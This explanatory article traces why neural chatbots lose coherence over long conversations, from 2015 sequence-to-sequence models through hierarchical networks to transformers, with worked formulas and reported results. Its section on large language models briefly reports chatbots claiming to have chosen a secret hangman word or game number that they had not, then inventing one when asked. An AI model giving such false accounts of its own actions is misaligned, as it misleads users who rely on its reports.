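# Why neural chatbots lose coherence over long conversations

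## What it means for a chatbot to stay coherent

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in text or speech. The best-known chatbots today compose their replies with a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that training has adjusted to fit examples of text. Since the first neural chatbots appeared in 2015, their individual replies have become fluent and mostly appropriate, but they tend to lose long-term coherence in long conversations. Long-term coherence means that each reply fits the topic, facts, goals and commitments of the whole conversation, not just the last message.

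An invented conversation of eight turns (a turn is one speaker's contribution before the other speaks) shows the difference. A user writes that her sister's family is coming to dinner on Saturday and that her nephew is allergic to nuts, and asks what to cook. The chatbot suggests a roast chicken, which it says will feed the four of them and take ninety minutes. She likes the idea, and asks what to make for dessert and when to put the chicken in if everyone eats at seven. The chatbot suggests an almond cake and tells her to start the chicken at four because it needs three hours. She then says she is nervous because she and her sister have hardly talked since they sold their mother's house, and she wants to avoid that subject at dinner. The chatbot answers, "I understand. Family dinners can be like that." Finally, she asks for a shopping list, and the chatbot lists one chicken, four potatoes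 and four of everything else, although six people are coming.

Each of those replies is acceptable if one reads only the message before it, but the conversation as a whole fails in four different ways.

In the almond cake example, the chatbot forgets a fact from the user's opening message. The cake is dangerous only because of that fact.

The chatbot contradicts itself about the cooking time. It gave both figures, so a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the user or about cooking chicken.

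The remark about family dinners is a generic reply, which fits almost any conversation without contradicting or adding anything. After a few such replies, the conversation has lost its topic. Chatbots gave such replies before they used neural networks. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, used phrases like "PLEASE GO ON" when the user's sentence contained none of its keywords.

The quantities in the shopping list are right for four people, but the user never gave that number. The chatbot mistakenly assumed it in its first reply, where a human cook would probably have asked. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Speech and Language Processing* that current language models avoid clarification questions and so make incorrect assumptions about what their users want. Once such an assumption is in the conversation, the chatbot treats it like any other statement in later replies.

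*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of questions where the period under discussion has to carry over from earlier turns. When the small model Qwen-2.5-7B was given the correct earlier context, its score on the final question rose from 0.48 in two-turn chains to 0.59 in five-turn chains. When models had to continue from their own earlier answers, the score on the final question dropped sharply beyond four turns, often to nearly zero. The models named in the paper are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the drop may not carry over to those. The comparison still separates the effect of a long history from the effect of errors in it, since a longer history helped when it was correct.

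### Coherence and consistency

An utterance is the text of one turn. The conversation history is all the earlier utterances by the user and the chatbot that a model may condition its next reply on. Linguists distinguish local coherence from global coherence. Hockenmaier's university lecture course, *CS447 Natural Language Processing*, describes local coherence as coherence between adjacent sentences. The dinner conversation is locally coherent almost throughout.

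People maintain global coherence partly by building common ground, the set of things that both speakers take as agreed. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a telephone call to a travel agent. The client needs to travel in May, and the agent asks "what day in May", which shows the client that the agent has understood the month. Later the client muses about staying until Sunday, and the agent has to work out from more than one utterance that the return flight under discussion has moved by two days.

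Consistency is the part of coherence that requires a speaker not to contradict its earlier statements. The word is also used more broadly. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier work that used it for logical coherence, keeping to a persona, memory and stable values. Evaluators now use a meaning close to the narrow one. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that call other programs, has a language model grade each conversation for consistency, based on whether the assistant reuses facts it has already stated without changing them and avoids contradicting itself. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, breaks the requirement into cases. A system must not give conflicting cost or time estimates, reverse a product recommendation without cause, or lose details of a plan it proposed.

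A chatbot should follow users when they change their minds, so not every departure from an earlier statement is a loss of coherence. *SKG-Eval* (2026) describes a method that stores every factual commitment up to the current turn in a graph, removes any that the user has deliberately revised, and compares each new claim with the rest. If the user had written "make it fish instead", a later fish recipe would not count as a contradiction.

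A contradiction involves two utterances, so a checker given only one of them will miss it. *VISTA* (2025) tested this on dialogues in which a model's turn contradicts an earlier one. Adding the dialogue to the checker's input raised the F1 score by 9.3 points with GPT-4o as the checker and by 61.2 points with GPT-5. F1 combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flagged contradictions that were real. Most of the gain came from finding contradictions that the checkers had missed without the dialogue.

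### Generative, retrieval and rule-based chatbots

Whether a chatbot can fail in these ways depends in part on where its replies come from.

A rule-based chatbot uses hand-written rules to reply and to keep track of the conversation. One of ELIZA's rules turned "You hate me" into "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". Travel-booking systems, as Jurafsky and Martin describe them in a 2025 draft of their book, keep a form with slots such as destination and date, and ask about any that are still empty. A dinner planner of this type would have had a slot for the number of guests.

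A retrieval chatbot picks its reply from a stored set of utterances. An early example, built by Banchs and Li in 2012, searched a database of movie scripts for a suitable next line. Its replies were fluent because people had written them, though for other conversations.

A generative chatbot composes its reply piece by piece from a learned probability distribution. It can produce sentences that nobody has written before, so it can respond to a nephew's allergy and a house sale in one reply, but it can also contradict its own previous sentence.

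### What a generative chatbot learns

A token is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example splits into 27 tokens. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A large language model (LLM) is a language model with very many parameters, trained on a very large body of text.

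Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, applied this idea to whole conversations. Let a dialogue consist of utterances $U_1,\ldots,U_M$, and let utterance $U_m$ consist of tokens $w_{m,1},\ldots,w_{m,N_m}$. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives the dialogue the probability

$$P_\theta(U_1,\ldots,U_M)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m}),$$

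and each factor is in turn a product over the tokens of one utterance:

$$P_\theta(U_m\mid U_{<m})=\prod_{n=1}^{N_m}P_\theta(w_{m,n}\mid U_{<m},\,w_{m,<n}).$$

Here $U_{<m}$ is the conversation history before utterance $m$, and $w_{m,<n}$ is the tokens before token $n$ in that utterance. The product over $m$ multiplies together the probability of each utterance given all the utterances before it. The product over $n$ does the same for the tokens inside each utterance. To generate a reply, the program draws a token from the distribution on the far right, appends it to the text, and repeats.

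Both steps apply the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution. Every factor is conditioned on the whole history, so the formula itself omits none of it. A model that matched the true distribution of human conversation would contradict itself about as often as people do. Incoherence must therefore come from how an actual network approximates the factors, the conversations it learns from, or what its training rewards.

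In its basic form, training rewards a model for predicting the next token. Serban and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximise the sum of the log-probabilities it gave to the tokens in real dialogues. That sum has no separate term for coherence, so agreement with an earlier turn improves it only where the agreement makes some token easier to predict.

Perplexity, the usual score for such models, has the same property. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on real text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short reply the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

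Suppose one token in a 50-token reply, the cooking time, depends on something said ten turns earlier. One model uses the history and gives the correct token a probability of 0.9. Another ignores the history and gives it 0.1, and the two agree on every other token. Their average log-probabilities differ by (ln 9)/50, or about 0.044, so if the better model has a perplexity of 20, the other has 20.9, even though one gives the user a right answer and the other a wrong one. Serban and colleagues used perplexity because there was no established automatic measure of dialogue quality, and they conceded that it was unclear how well it tracked coherent dialogue.

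During training, a neural chatbot always predicts the next token from text that people wrote, a practice called teacher forcing. In conversation, it also has to predict from tokens it generated itself. Jurafsky and Martin note that its output therefore tends to drift further from the correct text as it generates more.

After next-token training, developers tune current LLMs on instructions paired with good responses, then train them to prefer responses that people or other models rated higher, and then reward them for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. These later stages can favour coherent replies, since a rater may well mark down an incoherent one. But Jurafsky and Martin describe the typical preference example as one instruction with two candidate responses, which is too short to contain a contradiction that takes ten turns to develop.

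### From recurrent networks to transformers

The formula does not specify how a network should turn a history of any length into probabilities for the next token. Chatbots since 2015 have used two main methods, with a couple of intermediate steps between them.

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. At token $n$ it computes a new state from the old state and the new token, $h_n=f(h_{n-1},w_n)$, and predicts the next token from $h_n$ alone. The state can in principle hold information from the first word, but that information has to survive every later update. If a user mentions an allergy in the opening message, the state must still contain it when the conversation reaches dessert. Over long gaps, the training signal that would teach the network to preserve such information fades, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

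An encoder-decoder has two networks. The encoder reads the input, which for a chatbot is the user's message or the conversation history, and the decoder writes the reply. In the simplest recurrent version, the decoder receives only the encoder's last hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin call this state a bottleneck because all information about the input has to pass through it, and the beginning of a long input may be poorly represented.

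Attention removes the bottleneck by giving the decoder access to all of the encoder's states. Before producing each token, the decoder scores the similarity between its current state and every encoder state, for example by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder then uses the weighted average of the encoder states. When it is about to name a dessert, the state for "nuts" can receive a large weight if training has produced suitable parameters.

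The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, uses attention throughout instead of recurrence. Researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation. Self-attention computes each token's representation from the other tokens in the same sequence. *Lecture Transformer Architecture* (2026) explains that in models that generate text, a position may draw only on itself and earlier positions, since otherwise the network could look up the token it is supposed to predict. A transformer takes the conversation history directly as text, so it doesn't need a fixed-length state to carry the conversation forward. The history must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take as input at once, which is now often hundreds of thousands of tokens.

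A transformer's parameters do not change during a conversation, so the text in its context window is its only record of the conversation unless developers add an external memory. If a user mentioned an allergy forty turns ago and that message still fits in the window, the model can access it as directly as the latest message. Whether the allergy changes a dessert recommendation depends on the attention weights and on everything the network computes from them.

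## Why the first neural chatbots were incoherent, 2015

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) showed that a neural network could hold a simple conversation without hand-written rules. Vinyals and Le, both at Google, took a recurrent encoder-decoder called sequence-to-sequence, already used for translation, and trained it to predict one person's reply from what the other had said. The encoder passes its last hidden state, which they called the "thought vector", to the decoder, which writes the reply by repeatedly choosing the most probable next token.

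"A Neural Conversational Model" (2015) describes two versions of a chatbot. One learned from an IT helpdesk's chat logs, about 30 million tokens of conversations typically 400 words long. It reached a perplexity of 8, compared with 18 for an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. The other learned from 62 million sentences of film subtitles and reached a perplexity of 17, compared with 28 for an n-gram model.

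The helpdesk version could guide a user through a remote access problem until the user reported that it worked. It did worse with a crashing browser. The user said early on that the computer ran Linux, but the chatbot then asked whether it was a Windows machine, said that the computer had Linux, and asked whether it had Windows XP or Windows 7.

The version trained on film dialogue answered many single questions sensibly, including some that needed a little common sense, such as whether a cat can fly. But it answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and the next question, "what do you do?", with "i'm a doctor". Vinyals and Le expected such contradictions from such a simple model and dataset, and thought the lack of a coherent personality would make it hard for the system to pass the Turing test. They also noted that it had no component to ensure consistency, and that it was trained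 to predict the next step, whereas people converse to exchange information over a longer time.

Vinyals and Le compared their film model with Cleverbot, a popular web chatbot, by putting 200 questions to both and having four people judge the answers. At least three of the four preferred the neural model on 97 questions and Cleverbot on 60. The rest were ties or disagreements. Cleverbot is a retrieval chatbot, though Vinyals and Le described it as rule-based. It searches saved conversations for something a person once said in answer to similar input. It contradicted itself too, saying that it worked in mental health and then that it had no job. The judges compared answers to separate questions, so their votes are little evidence of coherence over several turns.

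A group based mostly at Microsoft Research tried to make replies depend on more than the latest message. Sordoni, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Neural Network Approach to Context-Sensitive Generation of Conversational Responses*, collected 29 million Twitter exchanges in three parts: a context, a message that answered it, and a response by the author of the context. In their main models, a small network turns the words of the context and message, ignoring their order, into a fixed-length list of numbers $k$. The decoder adds $k$ at every step:

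$$h_n=\sigma(Wh_{n-1}+Vx_n+k).$$

Here $h_n$ is the hidden state after token $n$, $x_n$ is a list of numbers that represents that token, $W$ and $V$ are tables of learned parameters, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes each entry of its input into a fixed range.

In the experiments, the model scored up to 1,000 candidate replies from a translation system or a search engine rather than writing its own. With features for exact word matches added, it improved BLEU scores over context-sensitive baselines by 11% for the translation candidates and 24% for the search candidates. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with replies that people wrote. Human judges also preferred the model's choices, but by only about 2 percentage points.

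Sordoni and colleagues limited the context to one sentence to reduce computation and the burden on human judges. The replies could be incoherent even over three turns. In one example, a speaker says "good, but angry!", the other person hopes the anger dies down, and the model generates the first speaker's reply, "i hope so too, i'm not angry!!" Sordoni and colleagues noted that most outputs were generic and that longer ones tended to conflict with the context or with themselves.

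### A fixed-size state for the whole past

One possible explanation came from earlier research on translation. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) suggested that a fixed-length state lacks the capacity for a long sentence, and that the network may "sacrifice" some topics to keep others. Their recurrent encoder-decoder, translating English to French, scored 21.0 BLEU on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.9 on sentences of all lengths. An older system that translated phrase by phrase scored 32.0 and 33.3, so the longer sentences were not simply harder to translate. However, Cho and colleagues had trained their network only on sentences of up to 30 words, so unfamiliar length may account for part of the drop.

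A conversation is usually much longer than a sentence, and a state of the same size has to represent all of it. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) had introduced attention to remove this bottleneck, but when Vinyals and Le added it to their film model, they found no significant improvement in perplexity. This is not surprising, because they had trained that model to predict each sentence from only the one before it, so there was little input to compress. The model's claim to be a lawyer and then a doctor is also poor evidence of a memory failure, because its training had not taught it to use an answer from two turns earlier.

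### Gradients that shrink with distance

Even a state with enough room is useful only if training teaches the network what to put in it. Training works by computing gradients, which measure how much a small change in each quantity would change the prediction error, and adjusting the parameters accordingly. Suppose the network mispredicts token $n$ because its state at an earlier token $j$ did not record an allergy. To correct this, the error $L_n$ must send a gradient back to $h_j$ through every state in between. By the chain rule of calculus,

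$$\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial h_j}=\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial h_n}\,J_nJ_{n-1}\cdots J_{j+1},\qquad J_i=\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian matrix, a table of how strongly each entry of one state affects each entry of the next. For the decoder formula above, $J_i=\mathrm{diag}(\sigma'(a_i))\,W$, where $a_i$ is the sum inside the brackets at step $i$ and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.

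Let $\gamma$ be the largest slope that $\sigma$ can have, and let $\lVert W\rVert$ be the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a list of numbers. No Jacobian can then stretch anything by more than $\gamma\lVert W\rVert$, and the product contains $n-j$ Jacobians, so

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial h_j}\right\rVert\le\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_n}{\partial h_n}\right\rVert(\gamma\lVert W\rVert)^{\,n-j}.$$

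If $\gamma\lVert W\rVert$ is 0.9, at most 35% of the gradient survives 10 tokens and at most 0.003% survives 100. Over a 400-word helpdesk conversation, the surviving fraction is at most about $5\times10^{-19}$. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) derived a bound of this form and gave $\gamma$ as 1 for the tanh function and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid. Sordoni and colleagues used the sigmoid, so gradients in their decoder had to shrink if $\lVert W\rVert$ was below 4.

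The same product also describes forgetting. If it is close to zero, changing the early state barely changes the later one, so the network has in effect lost the early input.

When the factors are larger than 1, gradients can grow out of control instead. Pascanu and colleagues proposed rescaling any gradient above a threshold, and both chatbot teams of 2015 did something similar. Rescaling keeps training stable, but it can't recover the signal lost when gradients shrink.

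Vinyals and Le used long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design meant to reduce the fading. An LSTM keeps a memory $c_n=f_nc_{n-1}+i_nl_n$ alongside the hidden state, where $l_n$ is new content and the gates $f_n$ and $i_n$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each token. Along the direct path from $c_{n-1}$ to $c_n$, the gradient is multiplied only by $f_n$. If the gate stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after 100 tokens and about 2% after 400. Sordoni and colleagues shortened part of the path by feeding their list $k$ directly into the decoder at every word of the reply.

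### Why "I don't know" wins

The first neural chatbots gave vague answers even to short questions, which problems with memory or gradients can't explain. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a sequence-to-sequence model on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines and asked it, "How old are you?" Its highest-scoring reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". On a set of film dialogue, four stock sentences, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of such a model's replies.

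A vague answer can be more probable than any specific one, because the specific answers divide the probability among them. Suppose that 90% of people asked their age give it, and that their answers are spread evenly over 60 ages. Each age then has a probability of 1.5%. If 3% of people say "I don't know", that is the most probable single reply, and a chatbot that always picks the most probable reply will give that answer every time.

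If this account is right, drawing replies at random from the same model should mostly cure the problem, since nine draws in ten would give an age. Serban and colleagues observed this in 2015, when most of the highest-probability replies from their models were generic but random samples contained many topic-specific words and often seemed to keep to the topic. They also suggested other causes, including too little data, a history of only two turns, and training that gives punctuation and pronouns as much weight as nouns. These may have contributed, but the samples came from the same trained models, so the way replies were chosen must account for much of the blandness. Sampling one word at a time has its own weaknesses, which researchers later tried to address with latent-variable models.

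Li and colleagues rejected sampling because they thought it better to find the right objective than to add noise to a wrong one. They proposed to score a reply $T$ to a message $S$ by mutual information, which measures how much more probable the two are together than they would be if they were unrelated:

$$\log\frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)}=\log p(T\mid S)-\log p(T).$$

For a message $S$, the system chose the reply $T$ with the highest value of $\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)$. The last term penalises replies that are common whatever the message, and the number $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty.

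To continue the invented example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 1% of all replies in the data and "Twenty-five" makes up 0.01%. With $\lambda=0.5$, the scores are:

| Reply | $p(T\mid S)$ | $p(T)$ | $\log p(T\mid S)$ | $\log p(T\mid S)-0.5\log p(T)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.03 | 0.01 | −3.51 | −1.20 |
| "Twenty-five" | 0.015 | 0.0001 | −4.20 | 0.41 |

In this example, "I don't know" ranks first on probability alone, but the penalty reverses the order when $\lambda$ is above about 0.15.

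The penalty on probable replies also lowers the scores of fluent sentences, which are more probable than ungrammatical ones. Li and colleagues found that the model tended to select ungrammatical replies, so they penalised only the first few words, which largely determine the rest.

Li and colleagues also used Bayes' theorem to rewrite the score as $(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)$, leaving out a term that is the same for every reply. The second term measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. If "How old are you?" makes up 0.1% of all messages, then it came before 15% of the replies "Twenty-five" but only 0.3% of the replies "I don't know". A program cannot compute $p(S\mid T)$ until the reply is complete, so they generated a long list of candidates in the usual way and reranked it with a second network trained to predict messages from replies. Reranking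 does not help if every candidate is bland.

On Twitter data, reranking raised the ratio of distinct word pairs to total words generated from 0.107 to 0.270. Judges preferred the reranked replies to those of the ordinary model, but they had been told to prefer specific replies to generic ones, so the comparison partly tested whether the method worked as intended. Generic replies can do well in other tests. Serban, Charlin and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Deep Neural Networks for Dialogue*, found that when the dialogue history was short, judges preferred an LSTM's replies to those of a more varied model by 42.5% to 32.3%. They attributed this to the LSTM's generic replies, and added that users would lose interest if they received such replies throughout a dialogue.

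A chatbot that gives more specific replies has more chances to contradict itself. With the mutual-information score, the top candidate replies to "How old are you?" included "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "Five" and "Eight".

### Thousands of speakers in one model

Those ages came from different film characters, and nothing in the model made it keep to one of them. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (2016), Li, Galley and colleagues put the same questions in different words to a model trained on 25 million Twitter snippets. It gave its home as Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England, and its age as 16, then 18.

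Such a model learns an average over everyone in its data. If $v$ stands for a speaker, the probability of a reply $R$ to a message $M$ is

$$p(R\mid M)=\sum_v p(v\mid M)\,p(R\mid M,v).$$

In the training data, different people may answer "Where do you live now?" and "In which city do you live now?", so the most common answers can differ. A model that also conditioned on its earlier replies could correct for this, since a speaker who has just claimed to live in Los Angeles is unlikely to live in Madrid. Training on many speakers therefore does the most harm when the model uses little of the conversation history.

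Li and colleagues gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a persona embedding, a list of numbers that the decoder receives at every step along with the previous state and word. Training adjusted each user's numbers to make that user's actual replies more probable, without labels for age or country, so people who replied alike ended up with similar embeddings. If one British-sounding user has said that he lives in the UK, the model becomes more likely to give that answer for a similar user who was never asked where he lives.

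The embeddings reduced perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. To measure consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as "Are you vegan or vegetarian?" and "Do you eat beef?", and collected answers from 20 personas for each pair. Judges compared these answers with those from a model without embeddings. Leaving out ties, they found the model with embeddings at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. They rated it clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases, and rated the other model clearly more consistent in 1.6%.

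Li and colleagues called the gains "not spectacular". One persona lived in Jakarta but came from England, and it had studied business in one answer and psychology in the next. An embedding makes some answers more likely, but it does not record which answer the chatbot has already given. Later datasets instead supplied facts about the speaker as written sentences.

### What large language models changed

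Transformers removed the long product of Jacobians and, for any conversation that fits in the context window, the fixed-size state. Attention can connect two distant tokens within a single layer, so the number of steps a gradient must cross depends on the number of layers rather than the length of the conversation.

Current models rarely answer a plain question with "I don't know what you are talking about", but researchers still find too little variety in their replies, which they now trace mainly to training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes it to typicality bias, human raters' preference for familiar text, which models then learn to produce. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after preference training, a model's repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40 to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test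 of factual accuracy. Factual questions are a weak test of blandness, though, since a good model should give the same answer each time.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, but the evidence is disputed. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of its main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that much of the similarity comes from the responses all answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Replies that resemble each other across many users can still fit each user's conversation, so this is a milder fault than the one Li and colleagues found in 2015.

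LLMs still have a narrower form of the problem caused by learning from many speakers. They learn from even more people than the Twitter models did, but later training gives them a default character, and they can read their own earlier answers. Neither safeguard covers a fact that the chatbot has implied but never written down. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a secret five-letter word and told the user that the word contained no "A". When the user asked it to be honest, it said it had not chosen a word. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, but this one fits the model's design, since the word appeared nowhere in the conversation.

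*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) describes a similar test with Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host scores guesses at a secret number. In all five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number but had not. When asked to reveal the number later, it made one up in four games and said in the fifth that it had forgotten. Five games on one account are too few to estimate how often this happens.

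## Hierarchical recurrent models, 2015 to 2016

In a recurrent network, the signal between two words fades as the number of steps between them grows, so one remedy is to reduce that number. The hierarchical recurrent encoder-decoder (HRED) does this by running one recurrent network over the words of each utterance and a second over the sequence of utterances.

HRED was first used for web search. *A Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder for Generative Context-Aware Query Suggestion* (Sordoni, Bengio and colleagues, 2015) used it to predict a person's next search query from the earlier ones. Given "cleveland gallery" and then "lake erie art", it suggested "cleveland indian art", which reuses "cleveland" from the first query. Adding HRED's probabilities to a system that ranked candidate queries raised the ranking score by 3.3% overall and by 7% in sessions of five or more queries. In those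 long sessions, HRED did best when it had the whole session rather than only the last few queries. This gave some reason to hope that it would help most in long conversations, although search queries are shorter and simpler than most utterances.

### From words to utterances to a reply

Serban and colleagues adapted HRED to dialogue in the same year, with utterances in place of queries. Their model has three recurrent networks, all of a type called the gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU computes each new state as a mixture of the old state and a proposed new one:

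$$h_n=(1-u_n)\cdot h_{n-1}+u_n\cdot\bar h_n.$$

The update gate $u_n$ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the dots stand for entry-by-entry multiplication. Where the gate is close to 0, the state keeps its old value. The GRU computes the gate and the proposal $\bar h_n$ from the old state and the new input, and a second gate controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal. Below, $\mathrm{GRU}(h,x)$ stands for the whole update of a state $h$ with an input $x$.

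The encoder starts each utterance from a state of zeros and reads it word by word. Its last state becomes the utterance vector $q_m$:

$$h_{m,n}=\mathrm{GRU}_{\mathrm{enc}}(h_{m,n-1},w_{m,n}),\qquad q_m=h_{m,N_m}.$$

The context network takes one step per utterance. Its state $s_m$ summarises the conversation up to and including utterance $m$:

$$s_m=\mathrm{GRU}_{\mathrm{con}}(s_{m-1},q_m).$$

The decoder starts from a transformed copy of that summary and writes the next utterance:

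$$d_{m+1,0}=\tanh(Ds_m+b),\qquad d_{m+1,n}=\mathrm{GRU}_{\mathrm{dec}}(d_{m+1,n-1},w_{m+1,n}).$$

Here $D$ and $b$ are learned parameters. At each step, a softmax over the vocabulary turns the decoder's state into probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts all three networks together to make the real utterances more probable.

In the dinner conversation, the user mentions the nut allergy in the first utterance and asks about dessert in the third. For HRED to avoid suggesting the almond cake, the encoder has to record the allergy in $q_1$, before dessert comes up. The context network then has to keep that information through two more updates, and the decoder has to use it when naming a dish.

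The search experiments suggest that the context network can learn what to keep. When Sordoni and colleagues inserted common queries such as "google" into sessions at random, HRED's advantage over the other ranking system grew from 3.3% to 9.9%. In one example, many entries of the update gate fell towards 0 at "google", so the network mostly kept its earlier state.

### A shorter path between distant words

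Serban and colleagues gave two reasons to expect HRED to outperform a flat network, which processes the whole history as one sequence of words. HRED's context state could represent common ground between the speakers, and HRED would have fewer computational steps between utterances.

In a flat network, a signal from the first word of a conversation passes through every word on its way to utterance $M$, which takes about $N(M-1)$ steps if each utterance has $N$ words. In HRED it takes about $N+M-1$ steps. With ten utterances of 15 words, the signal takes 135 steps to reach the last utterance in the flat network and 24 in HRED: 14 to reach the end of the first utterance, one to enter the context network, eight to cross it and one to enter the decoder.

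If, for illustration, 95% of the signal survives each step, the flat network retains $0.95^{135}$, or about 0.001, and HRED retains $0.95^{24}$, or about 0.29. A gated network that learns to retain nearly everything would gain less from the shorter path. The calculation also assumes that the utterance vector captured the word, and this encoding step later turned out to be the weaker part of the design.

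### The MovieTriples experiment

Serban and colleagues tested HRED on MovieTriples, a dataset they built from film scripts. It has 196,308 training dialogues of three turns each, with an average of 53 tokens per dialogue. They replaced all names with one placeholder and all numbers with another, so researchers could not use the data to test whether a model remembered a specific name or number.

They also pretrained some models on 5.5 million question-answer pairs from film subtitles before training them on MovieTriples. One of these was a bidirectional HRED, whose encoder reads each utterance both forwards and backwards, since the last state of a one-way encoder may have lost the beginning of a long utterance. The test perplexities were:

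| Model | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Flat recurrent network | 35.63 | 27.09 |
| HRED | 36.59 | 27.14 |
| Bidirectional HRED | not reported | 26.81 |

Pretraining lowered perplexity by 8.5 points for the flat network and 9.5 for HRED. Changing the architecture never changed perplexity by more than one point, and without pretraining the flat network did better. The bidirectional HRED's small lead is weak evidence for hierarchy, because the flat network it was compared with read in only one direction.

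Nor did hierarchy cure generic replies. The bidirectional HRED's most probable answer to "what's the matter, honey?" was "I don't know".

Serban and colleagues argued that HRED had overfitted a small dataset, and that the differences between architectures should grow with more data and longer dialogues. The path-length argument supports the second point. With three utterances of 18 words, the first word is 36 steps from the third utterance in a flat network and 20 in HRED. If each step retains 95% of the signal, HRED retains about twice as much as the flat network, compared with about 300 times as much in the ten-utterance example. Three-turn dialogues were therefore a poor test of long-term coherence. Serban and colleagues also wrote that the bidirectional model's lead showed HRED's potential for long dialogues, but the experiment could not establish this.

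### Longer dialogues

Later researchers trained HRED on longer conversations, but its perplexity was usually still worse than a flat network's. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Attention Network for Response Generation*, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2017) used a million conversations from the Chinese social network Douban, where the average length before filtering was about six turns. HRED's perplexity was 47.47, compared with 44.51 for a flat network with attention. In *ReCoSa*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to 15 turns. On chats about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system, HRED's perplexity was 115.0, compared with 104.9 for a flat network.

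HRED did better on other measures. In the Ubuntu experiment, it had a BLEU score of 0.61 against the flat network's 0.42, though both are very low. Judges also compared each model's replies with those of ReCoSa, Zhang and colleagues' own model. They preferred ReCoSa to the flat network in 55% of cases and to HRED in 45%, which suggests that HRED's replies were somewhat better than the flat network's.

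Lan and Wei (2020) made the broadest comparison, in *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog*. They trained six hierarchical and two flat models under the same settings on four datasets, and concluded that every hierarchical model except HRAN (Xing et al., 2017) was worse than the flat ones. They used only automatic scores, because human judgments of so many models would have been too expensive.

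### Attention over words and utterances

HRED compresses an utterance into a vector before the decoder has written anything, and the vector stays the same for the whole reply. HRAN, short for hierarchical recurrent attention network, recomputes it for every word of the reply. Before it writes word $t$, it gives each word $j$ of each earlier utterance $i$ a weight $\alpha_{i,t,j}$ and takes a weighted sum of the encoder's states:

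$$q_{i,t}=\sum_j\alpha_{i,t,j}\,h_{i,j}.$$

A context network then runs over these vectors from the latest utterance back to the earliest and produces a state $s_{i,t}$ for each. A second set of weights $\beta_{i,t}$ combines those states into one vector for the decoder:

$$c_t=\sum_i\beta_{i,t}\,s_{i,t}.$$

The word weights depend on the decoder's state and on later utterances. Xing and colleagues chose this reverse order because later utterances often reveal which part of an earlier one mattered. In one conversation, a woman 160 cm tall asks why she can't find a boyfriend, and is eventually told that she insists on men over 175 cm. HRAN gave large weights to both heights and to "boyfriend", and generated a reply in which the woman says she doesn't care much about height.

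HRAN reached a perplexity of 41.14 on the Douban data, better than both HRED and the flat network. Judges preferred HRAN's replies in 27% of comparisons with HRED, preferred HRED's in 21%, and called the rest ties. Xing and colleagues also examined the cases where HRAN lost to VHRED, a version of HRED with a latent variable for each utterance. In these cases, logical contradictions made up 52% of HRAN's errors, generic replies 27%, and irrelevant replies only 8%, so attention had done more for relevance than for consistency.

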